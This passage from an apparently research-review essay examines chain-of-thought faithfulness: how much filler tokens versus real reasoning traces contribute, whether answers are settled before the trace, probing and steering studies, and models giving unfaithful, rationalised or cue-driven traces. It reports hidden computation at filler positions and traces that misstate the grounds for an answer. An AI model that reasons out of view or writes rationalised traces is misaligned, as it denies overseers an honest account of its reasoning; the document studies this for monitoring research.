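Suppose a model assigns an answer a probability of 0.25 when it answers directly, 0.35 after filler and 0.99 after its trace. The filler adds log₂(0.35/0.25) ≈ 0.49 bits and the trace's content adds another log₂(0.99/0.35) ≈ 1.50 bits, for a total of 1.99.

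Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems. The model solved 45.2% of them directly, 51.0% after filler that counted to 300, and 90.6% with a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens. Filler therefore accounts for 5.8 of the 45.4 percentage points that reasoning adds, or about an eighth. The filler was much shorter than the reasoning budget, but longer filler would probably not have helped, since the model solved only 50.2% of the problems after counting to 3,000.

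The first gain leaves out some of the computation, though, because a long series of dependent steps still needs real text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a model's opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation it can do without interpretable intermediate steps. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) finds that its version of the measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has grown slowly in recent years. Filler doesn't increase that depth, so the further gain from real text includes the serial computation that written results make possible.

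Filler, such as a page of dots, can also worsen the model's answers. The first gain is then negative, and the second overstates how much the real text contributed.

### From no gain to some gain

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced traces with strings of " ..." tokens, up to the length of the longest of 100 traces for each question. The extra tokens alone did not raise accuracy on any of the eight tasks, including AQuA, where the real trace raised it by 15 points. Accuracy fell slightly on TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA, perhaps because such strings were unlike the model's training text.

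*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that the transformer architecture doesn't prevent models from benefiting from filler. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), small transformers learned to use filler, but only when their training included worked solutions for the same task and those solutions split into parallel parts.

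Some later models benefit without any such training. In Greenblatt's tests, filler made no measurable difference to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. On the competition problems, it raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by about six or seven points each.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested thirteen large models. Each prompt had ten worked examples. In the filler condition, filler came before the answer in both the examples and the new question. The results below are for seven of the models, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The nested arithmetic problems have five to seven operations each.

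| Model | Nested arithmetic, no filler | Change with filler | Four-digit multiplication, no filler | Change with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | +11.2 | 71.8% | +10.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | +10.7 | 96.0% | +1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% | +8.7 | 61.0% | +4.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | −1.8 | 70.6% | +7.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% | +0.6 | 77.0% | +5.7 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | +1.5 | 42.2% | −3.0 |
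| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | −1.3 | 69.6% | −0.4 |

Baherwani and colleagues put the largest gain across all kinds of filler at 13 points. They also found a 30-point gain for Claude Opus 4.6 on nested arithmetic, but it isn't reliable because they discarded outputs in which a model reasoned openly before answering. Opus 4.6 did this in about 90% of its outputs, so the problems that remained were probably easier. Opus 4.5 showed the same effect on a smaller scale. Its accuracy was 67.4% when they discarded such outputs, but 57.0% when they prevented open reasoning by writing the word "Answer:" for the model. The interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow this fix.

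The kind of filler can greatly affect accuracy. In one set-up, Qwen3.5-397B solved 90.6% of the multiplications with no filler. Adding Fibonacci numbers raised this by 1.5 points, while adding a list of animals lowered it to almost zero, because the model stopped using the short answer format and produced very long outputs. A researcher who tests only one kind of filler could therefore mistake a formatting failure for evidence that extra positions don't help.

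### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies include the DeepSeek V3 family, so we can compare tasks while keeping the model roughly constant. Brauer and colleagues used problems with a known intermediate value. In one task, the model has to find a sum such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. In another, it has to add two elements' atomic numbers. In a third, it is given a system of equations, such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, and has to find 3da − 79.

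| Study | Task | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Nested arithmetic | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| Greenblatt | Competition maths | 28.2% | 30.4% |
| Baherwani and colleagues (V3.2) | Nested arithmetic | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Baherwani and colleagues (V3.2) | Four-digit multiplication | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Adding a number to one fact | 54% | 72% |
| Brauer and colleagues | Adding two facts | 21.1% | 24.1% |
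| Brauer and colleagues | System of equations | 31.1% | 61.0% |

Filler did nothing measurable for nested arithmetic and nearly doubled accuracy on the equations, so a study's average depends heavily on which tasks it includes. How easily a task splits into parallel parts doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the equations form a chain in which each value depends on the one before. The chain is short, and the model solved 31.1% of the problems in a single pass with no filler. Filler seems to help most with problems that are just within a model's reach. On nested arithmetic, where Qwen3.5-397B got about 1% of problems right, no kind of filler made a difference.

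The effect of filler also depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, 13 of 17 kinds of filler lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication at one filler length. With two worked examples that contained the filler, all 17 raised it, by three points on average. The prompt that Lanham and colleagues print has no such examples, which might have hidden a small benefit. But the missing examples can't fully explain their result, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 didn't benefit from filler even when Greenblatt gave them ten examples.

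*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* fits this account less well. Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) tested models of 1.7 to 32 billion parameters without examples or filler training, and reported gains of up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions. The smallest model gained the most. They tried six characters, including spaces, dashes and full stops, at lengths from 16 to 8,192 tokens, so the largest gain overstates what a typical choice of character and length would achieve. Beyond 1,024 tokens, accuracy usually fell to between 20% and 30%, which is about chance with four options. Jang and colleagues attribute the gains to extra computational capacity. In a 1.7-billion-parameter model, filler might also change which answer letter the model is most likely to choose without helping it solve the question.

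### Whether the gain is extra computation

A prompt with filler usually also mentions the filler, and that wording might encourage a model to try harder. Greenblatt tested this with Opus 4.5 and found that the gain came from the filler tokens themselves. Accuracy was 51.1% with the usual explanation that the filler gave the model space to process the problem, 50.4% with no explanation, and 51.1% with the filler numbers described as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the 45.2% for a direct answer.

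The position of the filler matters too. On four-digit multiplication, Opus 4.5 scored 80.7% when Baherwani and colleagues put a repeated word, "pause", after the question, 73.4% when they put it before, and 71.8% with no filler. We would expect this if the model were working on the problem at the filler positions, because a transformer's tokens can't attend to later ones, so filler before the question can't use it. But moving the filler also changes the distance between the question and the answer, so the result doesn't rule out an effect of distance alone.

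Baherwani and colleagues ran a more direct test in Qwen3-235B by blocking attention from the filler to everything before it, including the question. On multiplication with no worked examples, counting filler had raised accuracy from 57.3% to 60.9%, and accuracy was still 60.7% with attention blocked. In a second set of runs, accuracy was 41.8% without filler, 47.2% with it and 48.8% with attention blocked.

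The filler in these runs could not have held any computation about the numbers to be multiplied, so the gain must have come from something else, perhaps a change in the answer's position or in how the model spread its attention. The gain was small and came from one model on one task, but it means we can't assume that the first term in the division above is unwritten reasoning. An experimenter who claims that it is has to show that the filler positions hold something specific to the question.

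### Intermediate results at the filler positions

Brauer and colleagues looked for such content in DeepSeek V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2. They used the logit lens, which converts the activations at any layer into the tokens they would predict if they went straight to the model's output. When the task was to add two facts, the first fact tended to appear at the early filler positions and the second at later ones. In problems the model got right, the sum then appeared in the last layers just before the answer. In problems it got wrong, both facts were usually there but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

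The logit lens shows that a value is present, but the model might not use it. One experiment tested this with pairs of problems that added the same number to different facts. The stored activations at the filler positions were copied from the first problem into the second, while the text stayed the same. The first problem's answer rose from 96th place to 11th among the possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

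On the systems of equations, the transplant raised the other problem's answer from 236th place to 15th. It changed the model's answer 34.7% of the time, but to the other problem's answer only 6.4% of the time. The model therefore uses the filler positions, but it also seems to draw on the question directly, and mixing the two often produces an answer that belongs to neither problem.

A finer transplant on the task of adding two facts supports the same conclusion. Copying only the 12 filler positions where the first fact was readable raised the other answer by 65 places, while copying the remaining 41 raised it by 12 places. An effect of length or distance wouldn't be concentrated in the positions that hold the number. The blocked-attention test used a different model and task, so these results don't conflict with it, and filler gains may have more than one cause.

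Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover the hidden values without knowing them in advance. For each problem, they collected the 50 tokens that stood out most across the filler and gave the list to a judge, another language model that saw neither the question nor the answer. On problems the tested model had answered correctly, the better of two judges named the right values 82–94% of the time, depending on the task and model. The judge inferred some of these values. When they replaced the two facts in the list with random numbers, it still recovered both in 39% of DeepSeek's problems and 28% of Kimi's, presumably from other tokens such as the names of elements. The systems of equations give a judge no such clues. In those problems, the value of the middle variable was among the top two numbers 82% of the time for DeepSeek, without any judge.

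When the model solved the equations with a written trace, each intermediate value appeared in its activations just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values appeared across the layers in the same order as in a direct answer, but were spread over many positions, as we would expect from a model with a fixed number of layers.

Even a short computation may be enough for a simple hidden task. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 in its system prompt to reply "N/A" whenever a product was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and it multiplied just as accurately with filler when the product was even. Oddness is easy to check without multiplying, because a product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit. Filler made no significant difference with two harder conditions. Baherwani and colleagues also trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement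 learning to answer after filler. Its accuracy rose, but by the end of training it was just as accurate without filler.

### Repeating the question

A second copy of the question adds no information either, but it lets the model process each word of the question with access to all the others, not just the ones before it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias tested this in early 2025 on seven models told not to reason (*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, 2025). Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 combinations of model and task and never significantly lowered it. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops gave no improvement.

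Repeating the prompt helped most when the order of the text made the task harder. When Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had to name the 25th person in a list, with the question at the end, repetition raised its accuracy from 21% to 97%. When the models reasoned step by step, repetition helped in only five of 28 combinations and hurt in one. Leviathan and colleagues point out that reasoning models often begin by restating the request. Some of what a trace adds may therefore come from restating the question, and comparing the trace with a direct answer or a row of dots doesn't control for that.

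Greenblatt compared repetition with filler on the same problems. The two helped Opus 4.5 about equally, but repetition was more reliable for several other models. Repeating the question ten times raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on nested arithmetic from 25.0% to 33.3%, while filler (counting to 100) raised it to 26.2%, a gain that could be chance. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy rose from 53.2% to 68.3% with repetition and fell to 31.8% with filler, although filler helped it on the competition problems.

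To compare models with very different starting points, he converted these gains into time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take on problems that the model solves half the time. For the competition problems, Opus 4.5 estimated how long a typical qualifier for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, would take. Once a model is capable enough to benefit from repetition, repetition lengthens its horizon by a fairly constant 0.4 doublings, to about 1.3 times the original. The gain from filler grows more gradually as models improve, then levels off at the same amount.

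With five copies of the question and no trace, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems it had estimated would take a good student three to four minutes. If repetition lengthened its horizon by the typical factor of 1.3, the extra positions added roughly one minute. This figure is rough because the time estimates come from a model, but the gain is tiny compared with what Opus 4.5 could do by writing out its reasoning.

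### The same reasoning in more words

Real traces differ in length as well as content, and longer ones might help just because they are longer. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled many traces from each model for the same question. They paired a short trace with one at least 1.5 times as long that followed the same plan. A language model judged whether the plans matched.

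Across all of Qwen3-4B's traces, longer ones were less often right (correlation −0.25), because the model tends to write more when an attempt is going badly. Within pairs of traces that shared a plan, this relationship almost vanished. On MATH-500, the longer trace was 0.5 points less accurate on average for 13 independently trained reasoning models, and 1.9 points more accurate for five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Models not trained to reason showed no clear difference on MATH-500, but longer traces helped some of them on the easier GSM8K problems, by 7.9 points for Mistral-7B.

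Two traces with the same plan can still differ in content. Wang and Reid had a model label the extra text without telling it which answers were right. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer trace won than when it lost. For the DeepSeek models, checks were more common when the longer trace won, so some of the small benefit of length came from checking.

They controlled the content more tightly by having models rewrite traces in a concise and a verbose form with the same calculations. With the numbers hidden so that the model couldn't copy the answer, the verbose form typically had an advantage of one to four points. The direction was not very consistent, however. They used two methods to confirm that the rewrites were equivalent, and the verbose form did better under both in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and task where both methods applied. In a stricter version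 that replaced every number with a placeholder, the median advantage was 3.24 times as large. But a concise arithmetic trace without numbers is little more than a row of placeholders, so the two forms no longer had the same content.

Another experiment by Wang and Reid comes close to making the division described at the start of this section. They had Qwen3-32B rewrite correct GSM8K solutions at several lengths, leaving out the last step, and six models had to answer from these traces. A 19-word trace raised accuracy by 5 to 73 points over answering directly. They then compared padding the short trace to about 119 words with fluent but irrelevant text against using a real trace of about 139 words.

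| Model | Change from adding filler to the short trace | Further gain from real text of similar length |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +4.9 | +24.7 |
| Phi-3-mini | +1.1 | +11.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | −2.1 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | +1.0 | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | −2.5 | +7.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | −1.1 | +2.1 |

Filler recovered none of the benefit of a fuller trace in five of the models, but about a sixth of it in Mistral-7B, so Wang and Reid's conclusion that filler recovers none doesn't hold for every model. The short trace also already contained most of the steps, which left little room for filler to help. The experiment shows that padding a good trace is mostly useless, but filler could still help a model that has no trace at all.

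Compressing a model's own 300-word traces to about 27 words, while keeping the calculations, caused no detectable loss of accuracy on 300 problems. The model may still have needed to write the full trace to arrive at the content of the shorter one.

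## Whether a low contribution means the answer was already settled

When a trace makes little difference to an answer, researchers often conclude that the model wrote it post hoc. Lanham and colleagues reasoned this way about truncation in 2023. If further steps no longer change the answer, they argued, the model presumably wrote those steps after its conclusion was inevitable. Written out in full, the inference has four parts:

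1. The model gives the same answer when an experimenter removes the trace.
2. So the trace did not cause the answer.
3. So the model had settled on the answer before it wrote the trace.
4. So the trace is a rationalisation, an argument for a choice the model made on other grounds.

Removing the trace tests only the first claim, and each of the others could be false when it is true.

### A trace the model could do without

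In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small 2024 models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Every question had two possible answers. The models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether an action was socially acceptable, whether a statement about sport was plausible, and whether a statement followed from a short description.

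For each model and task, they took 50 questions that the model had answered correctly with a trace. In one test they replaced the trace with an ellipsis. In the other, GPT-5 made small edits to the trace so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The table gives the range across the five models, along with the trace's effect on accuracy, which was measured in a separate comparison.

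| Task | Change in accuracy from the trace, in points | Answers changed by removing the trace | Answers changed by a misleading trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | −10.4 to +11.8 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | −1.4 to +2.6 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | +7.4 to +11.2 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | −0.2 to +24.2 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Most answers stayed the same when the trace was removed, but fewer may have been settled beforehand. A model that guesses between two options keeps its original answer half the time, so a change rate of 20% could mean that the model was guessing on 40% of the questions. The result also depends on how the trace is removed. Replacing the trace with an ellipsis never changed Qwen 2.5 3B's answers on the logic questions. But in the accuracy comparison, which also removed the reasoning from the worked examples in the prompt, the same model scored 10.8 points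 lower without a trace, so it must have gotten wrong at least 13% of the questions it answered correctly with one.

Suppose a model gives the same answer without its chain of thought. The main objection to concluding that the answer was already settled is that a model able to answer directly may still use the trace when it has one. Someone who can add up a short bill in her head might use a calculator anyway. She would give the same total without the calculator, even if she had read the first total off its screen. To find out whether she relies on the screen, you would have to give her a calculator that gets the sum wrong.

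On the anachronism questions, removing the trace rarely changed the models' answers, but the models followed a misleading trace more than half the time. On the social questions, removing the trace changed even fewer answers, and the models mostly kept their answer when the trace pointed to a different one. Removing the trace therefore gives nearly the same result for both tasks, but the trace looks much like post-hoc reasoning only on the social questions.

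Cox and colleagues interpret both results as showing that the model forms an answer before the trace but abandons it if the reasoning contradicts it. The figures fit another account equally well, in which the model has no prior answer and uses the trace if there is one and the question if there isn't. The misleading traces also don't prove that the models used their own correct ones, since planting an error can change how a model processes the text. They do show that these models can follow a trace they don't need, so we can't conclude that a trace didn't cause an answer just because the model gives the same answer without it.

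### Reading the answer before the trace begins

A model that is forced to answer may work out its answer only at that point, so researchers who want to show that the answer was settled earlier have to look for it in the activations from before the chain of thought starts.

Researchers usually test whether the answer was already settled with a linear probe. They record a model's activations at one position for many questions, along with the answer the model eventually gave to each. They then choose weights so that a weighted sum of the activations predicts the answer. They keep the probe this simple because a more powerful classifier might solve the problem itself.

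Cox and colleagues placed their probe at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the trace. For each layer, they averaged the activations for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

w = μ_yes − μ_no

For a new question, the probe's score is the cosine similarity between the activations and w. The order of the options was random, so the probe couldn't succeed by detecting a preference for "(A)" or "(B)". They built each probe from 500 questions and tested it on 500 more. They report the AUC, the probability that a random "yes" question scores higher than a random "no" question, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

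The probes' AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on the anachronism and social questions, 0.81–0.96 on sports, and 0.69–0.88 on logic. Cox and colleagues point out that the probes did worst on the task where traces helped most, as we would expect if the models worked out those answers in writing.

However, the results for individual models show that an answer can be quite predictable before the trace even when the trace corrects many mistakes. On sports, the trace raised every model's accuracy by at least seven points, yet four of the five probes had an AUC above 0.9. On logic, Gemma 2 9B gained 24.2 points from its trace, the most of any model on any task, and also had the most accurate logic probe.

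Since these models were usually right, a probe that predicts their answers is also largely a probe for the correct answer. One anachronism question describes a man speaking into his iPhone during the bombardment of Iwo Jima. If the model's activations represent that mismatch, a probe can predict "yes" from them whether or not the model has settled on an answer. Cox and colleagues think that their probes pick up general concepts such as impossibility, which imply the answer in context. Wang (2026) argues in *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* that most reasoning happens in the activations, but he still treats a probe's success as evidence only about timing unless an intervention confirms that the model uses what the probe found.

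### Steering the answer

Activation steering is an intervention of this kind. The experimenter adds a vector to the model's activations while it writes:

x̃ = x + αw

Here x is the original activation vector and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. Cox and colleagues used the probe's w to steer the models away from answers they had got right. As a control, they added random vectors perpendicular to w and of the same length. Steering along w changed more answers than the control for every model and task, and the difference was clearest in the two largest models. But the control also changed many answers, often close to the 50% that random guessing would produce.

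In some steered traces, the model invented a fact that supported the new answer, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation. For example, one model steered towards "plausible" on a sports question wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other traces, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. One model wrote that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stall and papayas cost more, then rejected the statement that limes are the cheapest.

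They argue that confabulation is evidence against a general breakdown, because choosing a falsehood that fits the new answer takes intact reasoning. But breakdown seems to have been common. In a random sample of 200 steered traces, their judge model labelled 47 as confabulation, 40 as true premises with a conclusion that didn't follow, and 108 as false premises with a conclusion that didn't follow. This last kind became more frequent as the steering got stronger.

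The timing of the steering is a further problem, because it continued through every token after the prompt, including the answer itself. It could therefore have pushed the model towards "yes" at the last moment without changing anything settled before the trace. The model would then write sound premises followed by the wrong answer, as it did about the limes. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer. They have shown that a direction they can find before the trace affects the answer when they add it later, but not that the model's answer normally comes from that earlier state.

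*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* (ICML 2026) studies multiple-choice questions and finds a similar direction in three model families. The direction represents the model's belief that an answer option is correct, and it appears at the last few tokens of each option and the delimiter that follows. The model therefore seems to assess the options as it reads them. Steering along this direction made models confabulate a trace for the chosen option. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on questions that needed step-by-step mathematics.

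Reasoning models may behave differently. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on one, GPT-OSS 20B. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 for anachronisms, but on the remaining tasks it was considerably lower than in the other models. Steering changed barely more answers than the control, even for anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that this model decides more of its answers in the trace, though their steering method may also not work well on it.

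### Answers computed along the way

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, reached the opposite conclusion using arithmetic. A typical problem was

A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?

After three worked examples, the model had to find B and then A. Each combination of token position, layer and variable had its own probe, trained on 10,000 problems and tested on 2,000. No equation appeared in both sets, so the probes couldn't rely on memorised sums.

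On two-step problems like this one, the best probe before the trace identified the final answer 17.8–26.0% of the time across nine models. The figure was 17.8% for five of them, which suggests those probes had learned little more than which digit was most common. During the trace, accuracy rose above 90% in every model. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe could read B shortly before the model wrote its value, and A only once the model reached the last equation.

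Single steps were easier to detect early. Before the trace, the probe identified B about half the time in Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of the time in the 32-billion-parameter version. A model may therefore start the trace with part of the calculation done. Some problems contained an equation that wasn't needed for the answer. No probe identified its result more than 44% of the time, so Qwen2.5-7B seems to have done little of that calculation.

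Kudo and colleagues also copied activations from one problem into another. After the model had written its trace, changing the activations at the trace's tokens could change the final answer, but changing those at the original problem could not. Changes at the later steps had the most effect. This comes closer than Cox's steering to showing which of the two routes produces the answer.

The arithmetic experiment is consistent with the anachronism experiment, because Kudo and colleagues chose problems for which models should need a trace. Both studies find that the answer is hard to read in advance when it depends heavily on the trace. But the arithmetic experiment has little bearing on easy questions, where a trace contributes little and it is tempting to infer that the reasoning is post hoc. Their title is also stronger than their evidence supports. They call the traces faithful because the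 answers depend on them, which is the confusion between dependence and accuracy that nostalgebraist complained about.

### Answers the text has not yet revealed

*Reasoning Theater* tracks answers through the traces of two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. Linear probes on single tokens performed near chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which combine activations across tokens using learned weights. They trained these to predict the model's final answer from trace openings of random length. For comparison, they used Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which answer, if any, the text of the same openings had reached.

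On MMLU's exam questions, the probe was accurate from the start of the trace, well before the text revealed an answer. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, the probe and Gemini both began near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the rates at which their accuracy rose over the trace differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. GPT-OSS 120B showed a smaller contrast between the benchmarks, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind the probe even on the harder questions.

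In 215 of 522 MMLU traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in the final answer started at 90% or higher and stayed there. One question asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe's confidence was above 90% before the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. But on a question about Python, the probe first predicted the answer for an older version of Python, and switched at step 38, when the model identified the difference between versions.

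The researchers call traces like the first "performative". They take second thoughts and sudden realisations in the text to be signs of real uncertainty, and they write in their abstract that these occur almost exclusively where the probe's confidence shifts a lot. The rates they report differ less sharply, with such moments making up 2.0% of steps in the consistently confident traces and 4.5% in the others. Attempts to match individual second thoughts to shifts in the probe gave results that varied by model and dataset.

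Another difficulty with predicting an answer partway through a trace is that a probe can detect the words the model is about to write and appear to have found a decision, because a trace that compares options has to name them. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained two probes at the same positions in traces on logic puzzles, one to predict the option the model would name next and one to predict its final answer. At the token just before Qwen3.5-4B first named a wrong option, the probe for the next option was right 96.6% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% by chance. Even near the end of the trace, accuracy for the final answer was at chance sixteen tokens before the model stated it, and rose to 85.7% one token before.

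This doesn't seem to explain the MMLU result. When Han and colleagues used an attention-based probe on MMLU traces from Qwen3-8B, its margin over chance was about 40 percentage points larger for the final answer than for the next option to be named. They changed the model, task, positions and type of probe at once, so they can't say what reversed the pattern. *Reasoning Theater* remains good evidence that large reasoning models often have the answer to an easy question available from the start, but it has no intervention to show that the final answer came from that early state.

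A model's confidence in its answer can also change during the trace even when the answer doesn't. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability of the final answer after every step, mostly on commonsense and other tasks where traces are known to help little. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 changed their initial answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for reasoning models. Some of the traces that left the answer unchanged look post-hoc, since Qwen3-32B's confidence often stayed flat throughout. But QwQ-32B's confidence changed noticeably even when its answer stayed the same, as would happen if the model had considered alternatives and rejected them.

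### A mediation score

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, tried to measure directly whether an answer passes through the trace. They ran each model with and without a trace, then copied activations from the second run into the first at the trace's tokens, one layer at a time. Let Δ_trace be the resulting fall in the answer's log-probability, and Δ_control the fall when they did the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the trace. Apart from some safeguards against very small numbers, their CoT Mediation Index for a layer is

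CMI = (Δ_trace − Δ_control) / (Δ_trace + Δ_control)

with negative values set to zero. A value of 1 would mean that only the trace's tokens mattered.

On a small sample of StrategyQA questions, the index averaged over layers was 0.082 for Phi-4-mini-reasoning and 0.0065 for phi-4, a model nearly four times as large but without the same training in reasoning. It was 0.0014 for Qwen3-8B and zero for Qwen3-4B. On school maths problems, the index tended to be higher for longer calculations.

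A near-zero index doesn't necessarily mean that the trace didn't influence the answer. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that a model may move information from the trace to other tokens in its early layers, so that patching the trace in later layers has no effect. The control can also make the index zero, because its random tokens can come from the question. If disturbing the question does more damage than disturbing the trace, the index is zero however much the trace matters. With Δ_trace = 2 and Δ_control = 3, for example, the trace clearly affects the answer but the formula gives zero.

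The zero for Qwen3-4B is certainly not a fixed property of the model. When Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane patched individual steps in the same model on chains of invented facts, most patches changed the answer as predicted. The low score for Qwen3-8B is consistent with the small effect that Swaroop and colleagues found when they truncated its StrategyQA traces, so the answers to these questions probably don't depend much on the text. The index doesn't measure whether those answers were settled beforehand.

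### Contradictory answers in ordinary use

If a model settles on an answer for reasons unrelated to the question's content, it may defend contradictory claims. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using 4,834 pairs of factual questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", without adding hints or editing traces.

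Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no in 99% of its responses when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It still answered no 63% of the time when asked whether the salt flat is south of the river. In one of those traces, the stated reason was that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents.

They sampled ten responses to each question and counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. Its answers to similar questions had to lean at least 5% towards yes or no. The question it got wrong more often also had to be the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

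| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (base model) | 3.25% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (64,000 tokens) | 0.25% |
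| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking (1,024 tokens) | 0.04% |

These models all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and the rates were mostly lower for the stronger ones. The lowest rates are hard to distinguish from noise in the questions. The researchers estimated that about 2% of the pairs were still ambiguous after filtering, which is more than the share they flagged for nine of the sixteen entries. However, when they sampled far more responses from eight of the models with low rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still qualified.

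The contradictions might also arise inside the trace. Changing the order of a question could lead a model to recall different facts and then reason honestly from them. Arcuschin and colleagues checked the flagged pairs for this and found that, in the median model, 52% had inconsistent facts with no change of argument, which different recall could explain. Another 18% had a change of argument with no inconsistency in the facts, which different recall can't explain. They also report that probes could partly detect the biases before the trace began.

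Post-hoc reasoning could be common even if this test finds low rates of it, because the test can detect it only when the model's prior answer to one of the two questions is wrong. If a model recognises the right answer to each question at once and then writes a justification for it, both answers will be correct and the pair will pass.

### Evidence that would support the inference

A low contribution is better evidence of post-hoc reasoning when other observations rule out the alternatives. The direct answer should be stable across repeated samples and different ways of removing the trace, so that neither guessing nor an odd prompt explains why it matches the answer given with the trace. The model should also usually keep its answer when given a coherent trace for a different one. This makes redundancy less likely but doesn't rule it out, because a model may reject a faulty trace and still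 use a sound one.

If the answer was settled before the trace began, a probe should find the model's eventual answer at that point. It should do so even when that answer is wrong, since otherwise the probe may only be detecting the correct answer. The most informative experiment would change the model's early state, keep the words of the trace fixed, and stop intervening before the answer. If the answer still followed the early state, that state would have influenced it without going through the text. Kudo's patching is close to this design, but it used problems that models need their traces to solve. None of the studies above applied the design to easy questions in a large reasoning model, where *Reasoning Theater* found the clearest signs of early answers.

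Together, these results would still support only the third claim, that the answer was settled beforehand. Calling the trace a rationalisation also requires evidence that it misstates the grounds for the answer, such as facts or standards that change to suit whichever answer the model favours. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) gives a reason not to infer rationalisation from a settled answer. In its experiments, models with strong initial beliefs mostly gave the same answer with and without a trace, but unfaithful traces were more common when initial beliefs were weak.

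Lewis-Lim and colleagues found traces that were both probably post-hoc and accurate. They added a misleading cue to each question, such as a professor's opinion, and studied cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. On hard science questions, QwQ-32B's confidence in that answer was high before the trace and stayed fairly level throughout, even when the model openly wrote that the cue had decided its answer. By contrast, two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often grew more confident in the suggested answer step by step, through traces in which they never acknowledged using the cue.

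## Rewording the trace

A trace can change a model's answer through its meaning or through details of wording that a reader would overlook. A paraphrase can separate the two, because it changes the words and keeps the meaning. It should help the model about as much as the original did if the model uses the stated reasoning, but should remove most of the benefit if the model uses the choice of words, as with the invented comma code for the Huhulian sum.

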